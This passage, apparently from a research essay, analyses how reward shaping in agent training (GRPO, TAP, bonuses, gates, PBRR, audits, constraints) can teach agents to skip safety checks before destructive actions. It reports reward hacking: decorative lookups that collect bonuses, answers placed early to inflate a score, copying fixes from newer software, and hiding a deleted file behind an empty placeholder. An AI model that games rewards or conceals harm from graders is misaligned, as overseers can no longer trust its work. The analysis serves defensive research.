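Here $Z_R$ and $Z_H$ are the standardised reward and harm, and the weights $\mu_R$ and $\mu_H$ add up to 1. In a driving benchmark, the model stayed within the drivable area in 79% of scenes before this training. Combining reward and harm before standardising raised that to 89%, and standardising each before combining them raised it to 93%. In a mathematics test that rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, a 7-billion-parameter model got 73% right with combining first and 89%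 with standardising first.

The order of these steps matters a great deal in a calm group. If the software combines first, $\mu_R$ cancels in the division, and a lone check gets −5.57 however high the weight on harm is. If it standardises first, the check gets only $\mu_R$ times −5.57, and $\mu_R$ shrinks for as long as the agent keeps breaking the limit. So the recommended version should in principle be able to protect checks. Dong and colleagues don't state which version they used, what limit they set or how fast the weight could rise, and they trained for only 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench. Their result is therefore weak evidence against limits in general. But the driving experiment doesn't show that limits work when harm is rare, because violations in that benchmark were common to begin with.

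### How TAP weights the attempts

TAP starts from a model of the user. Suppose a user would be equally happy with a gamble and with a certain reward of some size. That certain reward is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, and for somebody who dislikes risk it is lower than the gamble's average. Dong and colleagues assume an exponential utility, $u(r) = -e^{-\kappa r}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means stronger aversion to risk. The certainty equivalent is then

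$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\kappa r}\right]$$

The risk-adjusted loss $\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa L}]$, where $L$ is the loss, approaches the ordinary average loss as $\kappa$ approaches zero. In the worked example, acting directly has a 10% chance of losing 1.5, and a check that removes this risk reduces the reward by 0.3. The average loss from acting directly is 0.15, which is less than 0.3, so an agent that maximises the average reward skips the check. With $\kappa = 2$, acting directly is as bad as a certain loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(0.9 + 0.1e^{3})$, about 0.53, so the user would prefer the check.

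To train on the certainty equivalent, one needs its gradient. Differentiating gives each attempt in a group a weight equal to its share of the total dissatisfaction:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\kappa r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa r_j}}$$

An attempt with more than its equal share, $1/G$, becomes less likely, and one with less becomes more likely. TAP makes one change, which is to standardise the rewards first. If $z_i$ is the advantage that GRPO would have given attempt $i$, then with $\kappa$ fixed at 2, TAP uses

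$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2 z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2 z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$$

Here is a group of eight attempts at the pricing-table task:

| Attempt | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP weight | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six shortcuts without damage (each) | 0.90 | +0.44 | 0.2% | +0.98 |
| One check, then the bulk action | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.6% | +0.95 |
| One shortcut that destroys the prices | −0.70 | −2.61 | 98.1% | −6.85 |

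GRPO slightly discourages the check. TAP encourages it almost as much as it encourages a lucky shortcut, and the seven shortcuts average −0.14 because one went wrong.

Without standardising, the weighting has less effect as training proceeds, because attempts at the same request become more alike, their rewards move closer together, and the exponentials become nearly equal. In the comparison on SafeTask, this version left Gemma-3-4B at 99.6% harm.

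The weighting can change which behaviour is best only if the reward has at least three levels. Here the levels are for finishing directly, finishing after a check, and doing harm. With a pass-or-fail reward, the certainty equivalent and the average both rise with the success rate, so the same policy maximises both.

Another risk-averse objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues used it in 2024 to suppress rare toxic text. But training on CVaR ignores most of the data. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a resulting deadlock called blindness to success. If the worst quarter of attempts all score the same, the gradient is zero, and the agent learns nothing from better strategies in the rest of the batch.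 *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second term so that successful attempts also count. TAP avoids the problem by giving every attempt some weight.

### Always checking or never checking

TAP's standardising can discourage checking in groups where no harm occurs. In such a group of 32 with one check, the attempt that checked has the lowest reward, so TAP treats it like a harmful attempt and gives it an advantage of about −31. In groups with harm, the same attempt gets a little under +1. For the pricing-table task, with a penalty of 0.70, its average advantage across both kinds of group is about −0.25, so TAP too would make checking rarer when only one attempt checks. If two of the 32 attempts check, each gets only about −15 in a group without harm, and the average rises to about +0.29. An agent may therefore stop checking altogether if it checks slightly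 too rarely at the start, but if it checks a little more often, it learns to do it every time.

The results on SafeTask fit this pattern. Dong and colleagues ran each of the 377 test tasks 16 times. Qwen3-8B did harm at least once in 87.0% of tasks after GRPO and in 59.8% after TAP. The harm rate per dangerous episode also fell by about a third. If TAP had taught the agent to check in a random third of episodes, the share of tasks with at least one harmful run would have fallen only to about 75%, since a typical task had two dangerous episodes. So the agent probably learned to check nearly always on some tasks and hardly ever on others. In six of the paper's example tasks, the TAP-trained Qwen3-8B did harm in all 18 dangerous episodes, including the three in the pricing-table task.

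This may also explain why TAP did much better on CAPE-Bench and τ-bench. For those two, Dong and colleagues sampled the danger in 40% of training episodes, then weighted the episodes so that it still counted as if it occurred in 10%. At that rate, a group of 32 shortcuts is almost never calm. They also kept only the CAPE-Bench task types on which each untrained model already took the careful path in at least 5% of safe episodes. Using the same sampling on SafeTask would test the explanation. It might also make the larger penalty work under GRPO, where calm groups held the check back.

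### Tasks built so that the shortcut wins

Dong and colleagues kept a task in SafeTask only if the shortcut had the higher average reward and the safe path was at least 0.25 better over the worst quarter of outcomes. On CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, they calculated how much reward to deduct for a check so that the shortcut would be exactly 0.10 ahead.

These choices make the study a good illustration of shaping exploitation. In SafeTask the careful path finishes the job whether or not the danger is present. Without penalties for calls and checks, it would earn 1 every time, and the shortcut would earn less because of the catastrophes. On CAPE-Bench the penalty for a check is between 0.215 and 0.25, so without it a careful path with one check would earn 0.115 to 0.15 more than the shortcut. The shaping terms give the shortcut the higher average reward in both, and GRPO moved the agents towards it.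 The study doesn't include a training run without those penalties, which would show how much of the increase in harm they caused.

The penalty for harm was also low. The median penalty on SafeTask is less than the credit for one finished task, although every catastrophe in the set is irreversible. In the pricing-table task, the shortcut has the higher average only if $D$ is below about 1.7. If a retailer would rather leave two clean-up tickets undone than lose 1,126 approved prices, a penalty that reflects this preference gives the check the higher average, even without assuming that the retailer is averse to risk.

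For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, every SafeTask request ended with a sentence that called the job routine and asked for as few tool calls as possible. That sentence may have raised harm, and it makes the shortcut look more like obedience. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-3-7B's requests didn't include it and GRPO still raised that model's harm rate from 84.8% to 99.3%.

All the figures come from a single training run, except TAP for Qwen3-8B on SafeTask, which is an average over three. The largest effects, such as 86.3% against 0.0%, are far too big to be noise in the test episodes, although that result comes from four types of task. The small effects are less certain. OLMo-3-7B's improvement on SafeTask, from 84.8% to 81.6%, could easily be chance, given about 750 dangerous episodes and one run.

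The study suggests that when penalties for calls and checks outweigh the average penalty for rare harm, ordinary training with GRPO can remove checks that an untrained model would have made, and can do so within 20 to 40 steps. The study doesn't measure how often developers' own rewards meet that condition.

### Are users this averse to risk?

Most people dislike risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence, including an experiment by the economists Holt and Laury in which participants chose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery. Across conditions, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, and 6% to 15% preferred risk.

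Whether an agent should copy this attitude is less clear. If the rewards already measure how good or bad each outcome is for the user, then under standard expected utility theory the agent should maximise their average, and a further adjustment for risk counts the user's dislike of risk twice. Dong and colleagues' approach makes sense if the reward is more like money, where losing twice as much can be more than twice as bad. The reward in SafeTask fits neither case, since a language model chose $D$ and $\lambda$ while writing each task. Risk aversion may therefore partly make up for penalties that were too low.

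TAP's fixed $\kappa$ doesn't describe a consistent user either. Because TAP standardises rewards within each group, the risk aversion on the original scale is 2 divided by the group's standard deviation. In the pricing-table task, that is about 4 in a group of 32 with three catastrophes and one check, and 46 in a group with no catastrophes and one check. A real user would hardly become ten times more averse to risk because the only thing at stake was the reward lost by making a check. $\kappa$ works more like a training setting that happens to favour caution, although Dong and colleagues describe it as the user's risk aversion and not a parameter to tune.

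Caution can also lose a user a lot over many decisions. In a small simulation, Dong and colleagues let a learner choose each year between US shares, treasury bills and cash, with returns drawn from 1927 to 2025. GRPO settled on shares, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, and TAP settled on treasury bills, which returned 3.3%. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people who always choose the safe option when saving for retirement end up much worse off, which is why financial advisers don't simply follow their clients' instincts. The argument for caution is stronger on the shared drive, because good and bad years partly cancel out in a pension, but a deleted contract is lost for good.

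Studies suggest that how much caution people want from an agent depends on the action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students, participants let an agent retrieve files freely, but nearly all wanted to confirm before it sent an email. The study attributes this to emails being irreversible and visible to others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Their willingness to delegate varied widely between areas of life, and in written answers they tended to want an agent that could do much of the work while they kept the final decision.

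New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These users may still want the agent to check its own actions, since a user who no longer reviews each deletion depends more on those checks.

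A single level of caution for all users and all actions is therefore hard to defend. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains one model that takes the level of risk aversion as an input, so a user could set it low for searching files and high for deleting them. The setting would still depend on the reward the designer wrote, so if $D$ is zero for some kind of harm, no degree of risk aversion will make the agent check for it.

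## Designing the reward so that harm does not pay

A designer can also change the reward instead of the training method. Researchers have proposed several rules for doing this, and each can be tested on the shared drive example. The careful path makes three checks and one deletion and scores 0.80. The bulk deletion scores $0.95 - 0.08D$, where $D$ is the deduction for losing needed files, so it scores higher than the careful path when $D$ is below 1.875. In a third behaviour, the agent looks up one file, ignores the result and runs the bulk deletion anyway. This decorative lookup takes two calls and scores $0.90 - 0.08D$.

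### Paying a bonus once

Designers often limit what an agent can gain by repeating calls by capping the total bonus, as Nong and colleagues do, or giving it only once per episode. The agent still gets a bonus for its first call, even if that call is unnecessary.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images and offered a bonus for using a tool at least once per attempt. The share of attempts with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but the gains were marginal. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), correct answers that included a call to a zoom tool earned an extra 0.1. The bonus increased both the number of mistakes the tool corrected and the number it caused. One of the two models called the tool more often whether or not it could already answer the question.

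A bonus can also reward calls that do nothing. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave a bonus that didn't depend on the outcome to agents that could either click through a program or call its functions. The agents called functions far more often but solved no more of the 48 held-out tasks. At least 98% of the calls ran without error, but none of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing. A check with this defect would be dangerous on the shared drive, because an agent could read an empty result as permission to delete.

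The opposite mistake is to give full marks for making no tool calls. *S1-VL* (2026) began with an efficiency score of this kind, and the model stopped using tools. The revised version gives nothing for zero calls, full marks for one, and less for each call after that, plus a one-time bonus for using a tool. This fixed the problem, but it makes one call the ideal number for every question, so the bulk deletion, which takes only one call, would get full marks for efficiency.

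Suppose the designer of the drive's reward adds a one-time bonus of 0.10 for making any check, with $D = 1$. The careful path then scores 0.90 and the bulk deletion 0.87, but the decorative lookup scores 0.92. The decorative lookup beats the careful path whenever $D$ is below 1.25, however large the bonus, because both collect the bonus and the decorative lookup makes two fewer calls. A one-time bonus of 0.05 for each of the three kinds of check would remove that advantage. Since this bonus only cancels the penalty for the calls, a simpler rule would be to remove the penalty.

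### Taking the bonus back after a success

Mirchandani and colleagues, whose ELLA method deducts all bonuses when the agent succeeds, also limit what a failed episode can keep. If there are $K$ subtasks that could earn a bonus, and success at the last permitted step $H$ earns $r_H$, each bonus $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{K}$$

Subtask bonuses are limited so that an agent that completes every subtask and then fails still earns less than one that succeeds at the last moment. In one of the paper's environments, with 36 subtasks and a late success worth 2 points, the limit is about 0.056 per subtask before discounting. An immediate success earns close to 20. A designer who knows that good solutions take far fewer than $H$ steps can allow larger bonuses, which guide the agent more strongly.

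ELLA helped most where the agent was unlikely to succeed by chance, such as when it had to find a key of the right colour to open a door. It didn't help where the subtasks were about as hard as the task itself, and it helped only slightly where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. It also needed 15,000 positive and negative examples per kind of subtask to detect when the agent had completed one.

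On the shared drive, every path clears the old files and counts as a success, so ELLA would cancel any bonus for checking and the scores would return to 0.80 and $0.95 - 0.08D$. This prevents a badly chosen bonus from distorting the base reward, but it also prevents a well-chosen one from encouraging the checks. If the designer counts an episode with lost files as a failure, an agent that looks up the files, ignores what it finds and destroys the contract keeps its bonuses, while a careful agent loses them.

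### Bounding the reward

Chatbots often train on a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to score answers. Its very high scores are unreliable, and an agent that pursues them can get worse. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

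$$r_{\text{bounded}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from a reference model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal. It can be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The model won 0.1% of comparisons after training on the raw scores and 70.8% after training with Preference as Reward. Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running average left the win rate at zero, so limiting the scores is not enough by itself. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. They think this is because much of the benefit comes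 from stabilising the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which GRPO does not use.

Bounding a reward limits the damage from scores that are too high, but it also limits the penalty for harm. If the careful path is the reference, it scores 0.5, and a bulk deletion that does no damage scores 0.537. A bulk deletion that destroys needed files scores close to zero, and no value of $D$ can push it below zero. The bulk deletion's average falls below 0.5 only when $D$ exceeds 2.74, compared with 1.875 without the bound. If the probability of harm were 5% instead of 8%, the average would be at least 0.51, and no value of $D$ would make the careful path score higher. A designer who bounds a reward should therefore leave the penalty for harm outside the bound.

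### Multiplying, so that one failure cancels the rest

When a designer adds scores together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Multiplying prevents this. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to assist financial advisers, with a reward made of four terms:

- *Format* is 1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise.
- *Correctness* is the product of three scores: whether every tool name is valid, what share of the required tools the agent called, and how accurate the parameters were.
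- *Efficiency* is 1 if the agent took as many steps as an annotated best solution, and falls towards 0 with each extra step.
- *Compliance* is −10 for breaking a regulatory rule, such as promising a return, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is the sum of four terms, and only the correctness score is a product. When Liu replaced that product with a sum, tool errors rose from 15% to 22% and task completion fell from 88% to 80%, because the model learned to offset a wrong tool with accurate parameters. The version with the sum did no better than a plain reward for success (21% tool errors and 82% task completion). The test set of 500 queries is private, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

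The penalty of 10 seems to have achieved less. The rate of rule violations was 6.5% after training on the plain reward and 6.2% after training on the sum of the four terms. Liu credits the final rate of 0.8% mainly to a later stage, in which the model learned from compliance officers' choices between answers. The automatic checker had missed subtler violations. In one, the model told an adviser that a client who withdrew money "may be losing confidence in the market", which the data did not support.

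Liu chose 10 so that any answer with a violation would score below any answer without one. That ordering holds for single episodes but does not carry over to average scores when an action only sometimes causes harm. Suppose the shared-drive example were scored with the same four terms, with a deduction of 10 for lost files, and the annotator had recorded the single bulk deletion as the best solution. The bulk deletion would average 2.2, which is 3 points minus an average penalty of 0.8 for harm. The careful path would score 2.0 because it would get nothing for efficiency. Liu intended the efficiency term to discourage redundant confirmation calls, but here it would discourage the three checks. If the annotated solution included the checks, the careful path would score 3 and the bulk deletion at most 2.25, even before the penalty for harm.

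A stricter design would multiply the whole reward by zero whenever needed files are gone. This is a *gate*, and it sounds decisive because a harmful episode then earns nothing. But the bulk deletion is harmless 92% of the time, so it still averages

$$0.92 \times 0.95 = 0.874$$

against 0.80 for the careful path. At these charges, the gate works only if the probability of harm is above about 16%. If the grader notices only half of the losses, the bulk deletion averages 0.912.

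A gated reward can also be multiplied by a score for how the agent worked. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes doing this for some coding tasks. A grading agent inspects each attempt and gives one score for the quality of the code and another for behaviour, such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of a change. The reward is the test result, 0 or 1, times both scores. In the drive example, a behaviour score of 0.9 for the bulk deletion and 1 for the careful path would reverse their order, since $0.874 \times 0.9$ is 0.787. But the decorative lookup averages 0.828 under the gate, and would still score highest if the grader gave it a behaviour score of 1 for looking.

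### Making the checks free

If the designer charges for the deletion but not for the three checks, the careful path scores $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The bulk deletion scores $0.95 - 0.08D$, so the careful path wins for any positive $D$. The table compares the rules, with $D = 1$ wherever the reward has no gate:

| Reward | Careful path | Decorative lookup | Bulk deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call costs 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
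| The same, plus 0.10 once for any check | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Every call costs 0.05, and lost files set the reward to zero | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Checks are free | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Checks are free, and lost files set the reward to zero | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Removing the penalty for checking has an advantage over giving a bonus for it, because a lookup adds nothing to the reward if the agent ignores the result. The careful path scores higher only because it loses fewer files, which requires the agent to act on what it finds. Mistakes by the grader also matter less. If it detects half of the losses, the careful path's lead halves but doesn't disappear, as long as the grader flags harmful episodes more often than harmless ones.

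The rule also stops GRPO from discouraging a lone careful attempt in groups where no attempt does harm. With no penalty for checks, all the rewards in such a group are equal and every advantage is zero. In groups where a shortcut does harm, the careful attempt gets a positive advantage. This works only if checks carry no penalty at all. With a realistic penalty of 0.01 per check, the careful attempt would again have the lowest reward in a group without harm, so the designer would also have to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

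Removing the penalty for checks doesn't make up for failures that checking causes. If the careful path runs out of steps in 10% of episodes, it scores 0.85, and the harm penalty $D$ must exceed 1.25 for the careful path to score higher than the other. Even without these failures, harm must carry some penalty, because the two paths tie at $D = 0$.

An agent gains nothing by repeating a check that carries neither reward nor penalty, unlike a call that earns a bonus. But nothing discourages the repetition either, and training can strengthen a useless habit that happens to appear in successful episodes. The problem becomes serious when another term in the reward favors extra calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues give credit for each step of a reference solution that the agent's calls match, and they note that this alone encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance of a match. When they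 removed their efficiency penalty, the combined score on three benchmarks fell by about 9 points.

An allowance is a reasonable compromise. The designer could leave the first lookup of each kind unpenalized for each batch of files and subtract 0.05 for each repeat. The careful path would still score 0.95, and a tenth identical lookup would be penalized like any other call. Somebody who knows the task has to set the allowance. Chen and colleagues estimate which calls are necessary by making some attempts without tools, but in the drive example, comparing success rates would suggest that checks are never necessary, because the bulk deletion clears the files without them. The unpenalized tools should also be read-only. If the agent can run any command through an unpenalized "lookup" tool, it can also use that tool to delete files.

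### Scoring efficiency apart from accuracy

Yan argues that no single penalty per call works well when the designer adds it to the score for accuracy. A large penalty suppresses calls needed to answer hard questions, while a small one has little effect under GRPO, because the difference between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the rewards. The argument about small penalties applies only to groups with both right and wrong answers, since GRPO magnifies the penalty when every attempt succeeds.

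Yan's method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), computes two advantages for each attempt. The first compares accuracy across the whole group. The second compares efficiency, but only among correct attempts, where an attempt with $T$ calls scores

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{T + 1}$$

A wrong answer gets an efficiency advantage of zero, and so does the only correct answer in a group. Training then adds the accuracy and efficiency parts, with weights of 1 and 0.15. Early on, few groups contain more than one correct answer, so the model mostly learns to answer correctly. As it improves, the pressure to make fewer tool calls grows.

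Yan trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images using code and search. Tool use fell from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, for instance from 51.0% to 54.1% on questions about scientific charts. Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five, though it stayed above ordinary GRPO on four. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also puts accuracy first and efficiency second. Across 18 tool-use environments, its method raised accuracy from GRPO's 87.7% to 89.9% with almost the same number of calls.

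HDPO protects accuracy, so it protects checks only if the judgement of accuracy includes harm. Even then the protection can be too weak. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 takes the careful path, the other 15 take the bulk deletion, and the judge marks any episode with lost files as wrong. Averaged over many such groups, the careful attempt gets about +0.24 from accuracy. It gets about −0.56 from efficiency, after the weight of 0.15, because it is the slowest of the correct attempts. The total is negative, so training would make checking rarer. If $T$ left out the three checks, the efficiency part would be zero and the careful attempt would keep its +0.24.

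### Repairing a reward from comparisons

All these rules require the designer to know which term is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), that learns the correction from people's choices. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned term $g$:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

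The procedure trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, such as an older system. A person says which episode in each pair is better. The program then adjusts $g$ to fit the answers and trains again. Where the original reward already agrees with the person, the program keeps $g$ close to zero. Where it disagrees, the program favours lowering the score of the worse episode over raising that of the better one, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that scores too high.

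The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks, including the traffic and diabetes simulators in which other researchers had demonstrated reward hacking. After two rounds of repair, it performed much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic. Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave a useful contrast. But a program generated all the preferences from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with human judges. In the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

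This method has difficulty with rare harm if the inputs to $g$ don't show it. Suppose a user compares a careful episode with a bulk deletion after any damage has come to light, and always picks the one that turned out better. In 92% of pairs, the bulk deletion removed no needed file, and the user slightly prefers it because it made fewer calls. In the other 8%, the user strongly prefers the careful episode, but a choice between two episodes doesn't record how strong the preference was. If $g$ receives only the calls, the best fit to these choices scores the bulk deletion about 2.4 points higher ($\ln(0.92/0.08)$), so the repair would strengthen the preference for the shortcut.

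If $g$ also has access to an inventory of lost files, it can avoid this error by attaching the low score to the loss itself. The user could also judge the decision instead of its result, and mark down a bulk deletion that did no harm only by luck. PBRR relies on a similar assumption to guarantee that the agent's policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. It assumes that the choices contain no errors and reflect how far each episode fell short of the best decisions, which the paper calls a strong assumption for comparisons of whole episodes.

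### Auditing the reward before training

A designer can find many of these faults before training by writing out a few paths and running the reward code on them. The first check is for gains the agent can repeat. Bahrpeyma recommends testing for profitable cycles, which on the drive means adding up the rewards for any action that leaves the files unchanged. With a penalty of 0.05 and a bonus of 0.02 for each valid call, a repeated lookup loses 0.03. If the bonus is raised to 0.06, the lookup gains 0.01, and an agent could keep collecting that until the episode ends. The same calculation would have revealed the gain of 0.09 per call in Srinivasan's environment.

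The designer can next remove one term at a time and rank the paths again. This test can miss a fault that either of two terms is enough to cause. Suppose the call charge gives the bulk deletion a lead of 0.15, a length penalty adds 0.10, and the penalty for harm subtracts 0.08. Removing either of the first two terms leaves the bulk deletion ahead, so neither appears to be responsible. Removing both restores the right order, so the designer should also test pairs of terms.

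Designers can also test the audit by adding a deliberately wrong term to the reward, such as a bonus of 0.20 for every bulk deletion. If a short training run with this bonus doesn't trigger an alarm, the audit would probably miss an accidental fault of the same size. Bahrpeyma proposes using misleading signals to test whether a method tolerates bad guidance.

Finally, somebody has to measure harm separately from the reward, since a reward that ignores lost files will rise even as the agent destroys them. For the drive, the designer could plant files that a colleague needs and have a program count how many remain. Rare harm takes many episodes to detect. At a harm rate of 8%, 100 episodes will almost certainly include a loss, but at 0.6%, the highest rate the user would accept to save three calls, it takes about 500 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Bahrpeyma advises tracking an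 independent measure like this alongside the reward throughout training, and comparing the results with those of an agent trained without shaping.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes audits of this kind on a large scale. For general office tasks, the developers added checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases, and wrote fake solutions that looked correct but didn't solve the task. For coding tasks, an agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent judged the results and looked for disagreements with the reward. A passing solution that the second agent judged wrong pointed to a gap in the tests. A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for ways to pass without doing the work, such as installing a newer version of the software and copying the fix from it. The hack agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in earlier training. The developers kept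 fixing these and rerunning the hack agent until it could find no exploit in any environment.

Some exploits still appeared during training. A grading agent set the reward of every confirmed case to zero, and the confirmed share stayed below 2%. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean nearly 500 confirmed exploits per step, plus any the grader missed. The search before training was evidently worthwhile, but it can't replace monitoring, because the agent keeps changing during training.

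In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A model that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Detectors trained in one area also helped in others, so an audit of one set of tools may reveal something about the rest.

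### Does every new term add something to exploit?

Critics of elaborate rewards can point to cases in which a fix created a new loophole. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to crop images, scores the model's answer before and after each use of the tool. When the researchers added the two scores, the model learned to write its answer early in its reasoning, which raised the first score. Its accuracy climbed quickly, then levelled off and ended below that of a model trained on accuracy alone. Rewarding only the difference between the two scores removed the exploit, because a higher first score then reduced the reward. The simple pass-or-fail reward in *MUA-RL* has no such term to exploit.

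The reply is that an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. ELLA's locked door is one example. In another, Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the bonus for naming the right tool, and the combined score fell by about 9 points. Both sides have good evidence, and the better choice depends on how often the untrained agent succeeds. An agent that already clears the drive in most attempts needs little guidance to clear it, and a penalty or bonus left in its reward mostly affects how it clears the drive.

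The objection is also weaker against some repairs than others. Removing the deduction for checks adds no new source of reward. A penalty for lost files adds a term, but the designer needs it, because when $D$ is zero, removing the deduction only produces a tie. An agent can avoid this penalty by hiding a loss instead of preventing it, for example by leaving an empty file with the contract's name where the grader will look for it.

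## Limits on tools outside the reward

An agent can hide the loss of a contract only if it can delete the contract. Instead of deducting reward for the loss, a designer can withhold the deletion tool or have software block each deletion until someone approves it. These limits hold however the designer sets the bonuses and penalties, so they are most useful for harms that are hard to set a penalty for.

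### Ruling a harm out instead of pricing it

A penalty lets an agent trade harm against other terms in the reward. With a penalty of $D = 1$ for losing a colleague's files and a charge of 0.05 per tool call, the loss counts the same as 20 calls, so training will favor a policy that carries some risk of the loss if it saves enough calls. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that penalties are usually the wrong way to handle a non-negotiable requirement. They would keep penalties for softer preferences, and saving a few tool calls is a good example.

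The usual way to write down such a requirement is a constrained decision problem. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Altman (1999). The agent still maximises its average return $J_R$, but only over policies whose average cost $J_C$ stays below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \alpha$$

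If an episode counts as 1 when needed files are gone and 0 otherwise, then $J_C$ is the rate of harm and $\alpha$ is a *harm budget*. A *hard limit* is stricter because it must hold every time, not just on average. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) studies the version that applies at every step.

Suppose the agent can clear the drive with either of two tools. The archive tool needs four calls and never loses anything, while the bulk-delete tool needs one call and has the usual 8% risk of harm. Before any penalty for harm, an episode scores 0.80 with the archive tool and 0.95 with the bulk-delete tool. If the agent uses the bulk-delete tool in a fraction $p$ of episodes, its average score is $0.80 + 0.15p$, and it does harm in a fraction $0.08p$ of episodes.

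| Rule | Best share of bulk deletions | Harm rate | Average reward before any penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, no harm at all | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Harm budget of 2% | 25% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Penalty, $D = 1$ | 100% | 8% | 0.95 |
| Penalty, $D = 3$ | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

No penalty makes the policy in the second row the only optimal one. If the penalty is below 1.875, the agent scores highest by always using the bulk-delete tool. If it is above 1.875, the agent scores highest by never using the tool, and at exactly 1.875 every value of $p$ scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same difficulty in a monitoring task, where the only suitable weights made every policy equally good, so they did not help find the right one.

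Sometimes no penalty weight makes the right answer even tie for best. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For positive $c$, this curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the lowest point is $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. The right answer lies between the two ends, so no value of $c$ produces it.

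A limit also keeps working when other parts of the reward change. If the designer doubles the deduction per call to 0.10, the tools score 0.60 and 0.90, and the threshold for $D$ rises to 3.75. A penalty of 3, which used to favour the archive tool, is now too small, so the reward favours bulk deletion. The hard limit and the budget give the same behaviour as before. On accountability, Ramirez and colleagues add that raising a harm budget from 0 to 2% is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning.

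A budget, though, is poorly suited to irreversible losses. An agent with a budget of 2% has an incentive to use all of it, and because the budget limits only the average loss, the losses could all fall on one department. A hard limit on outcomes can be too strict. If the archive tool lost files even once in a thousand episodes, neither tool would satisfy the limit, and the agent could only leave the drive alone.

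Training is an unreliable way to impose limits on an agent. Dong and colleagues got mixed results in experiments with a penalty for harm that rises until the agent complies, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model which meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. Software that controls the tools doesn't have this weakness. It can enforce a rule such as "never run a bulk deletion without approval", though not one such as "never lose a needed file".

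### Limits on the tools themselves

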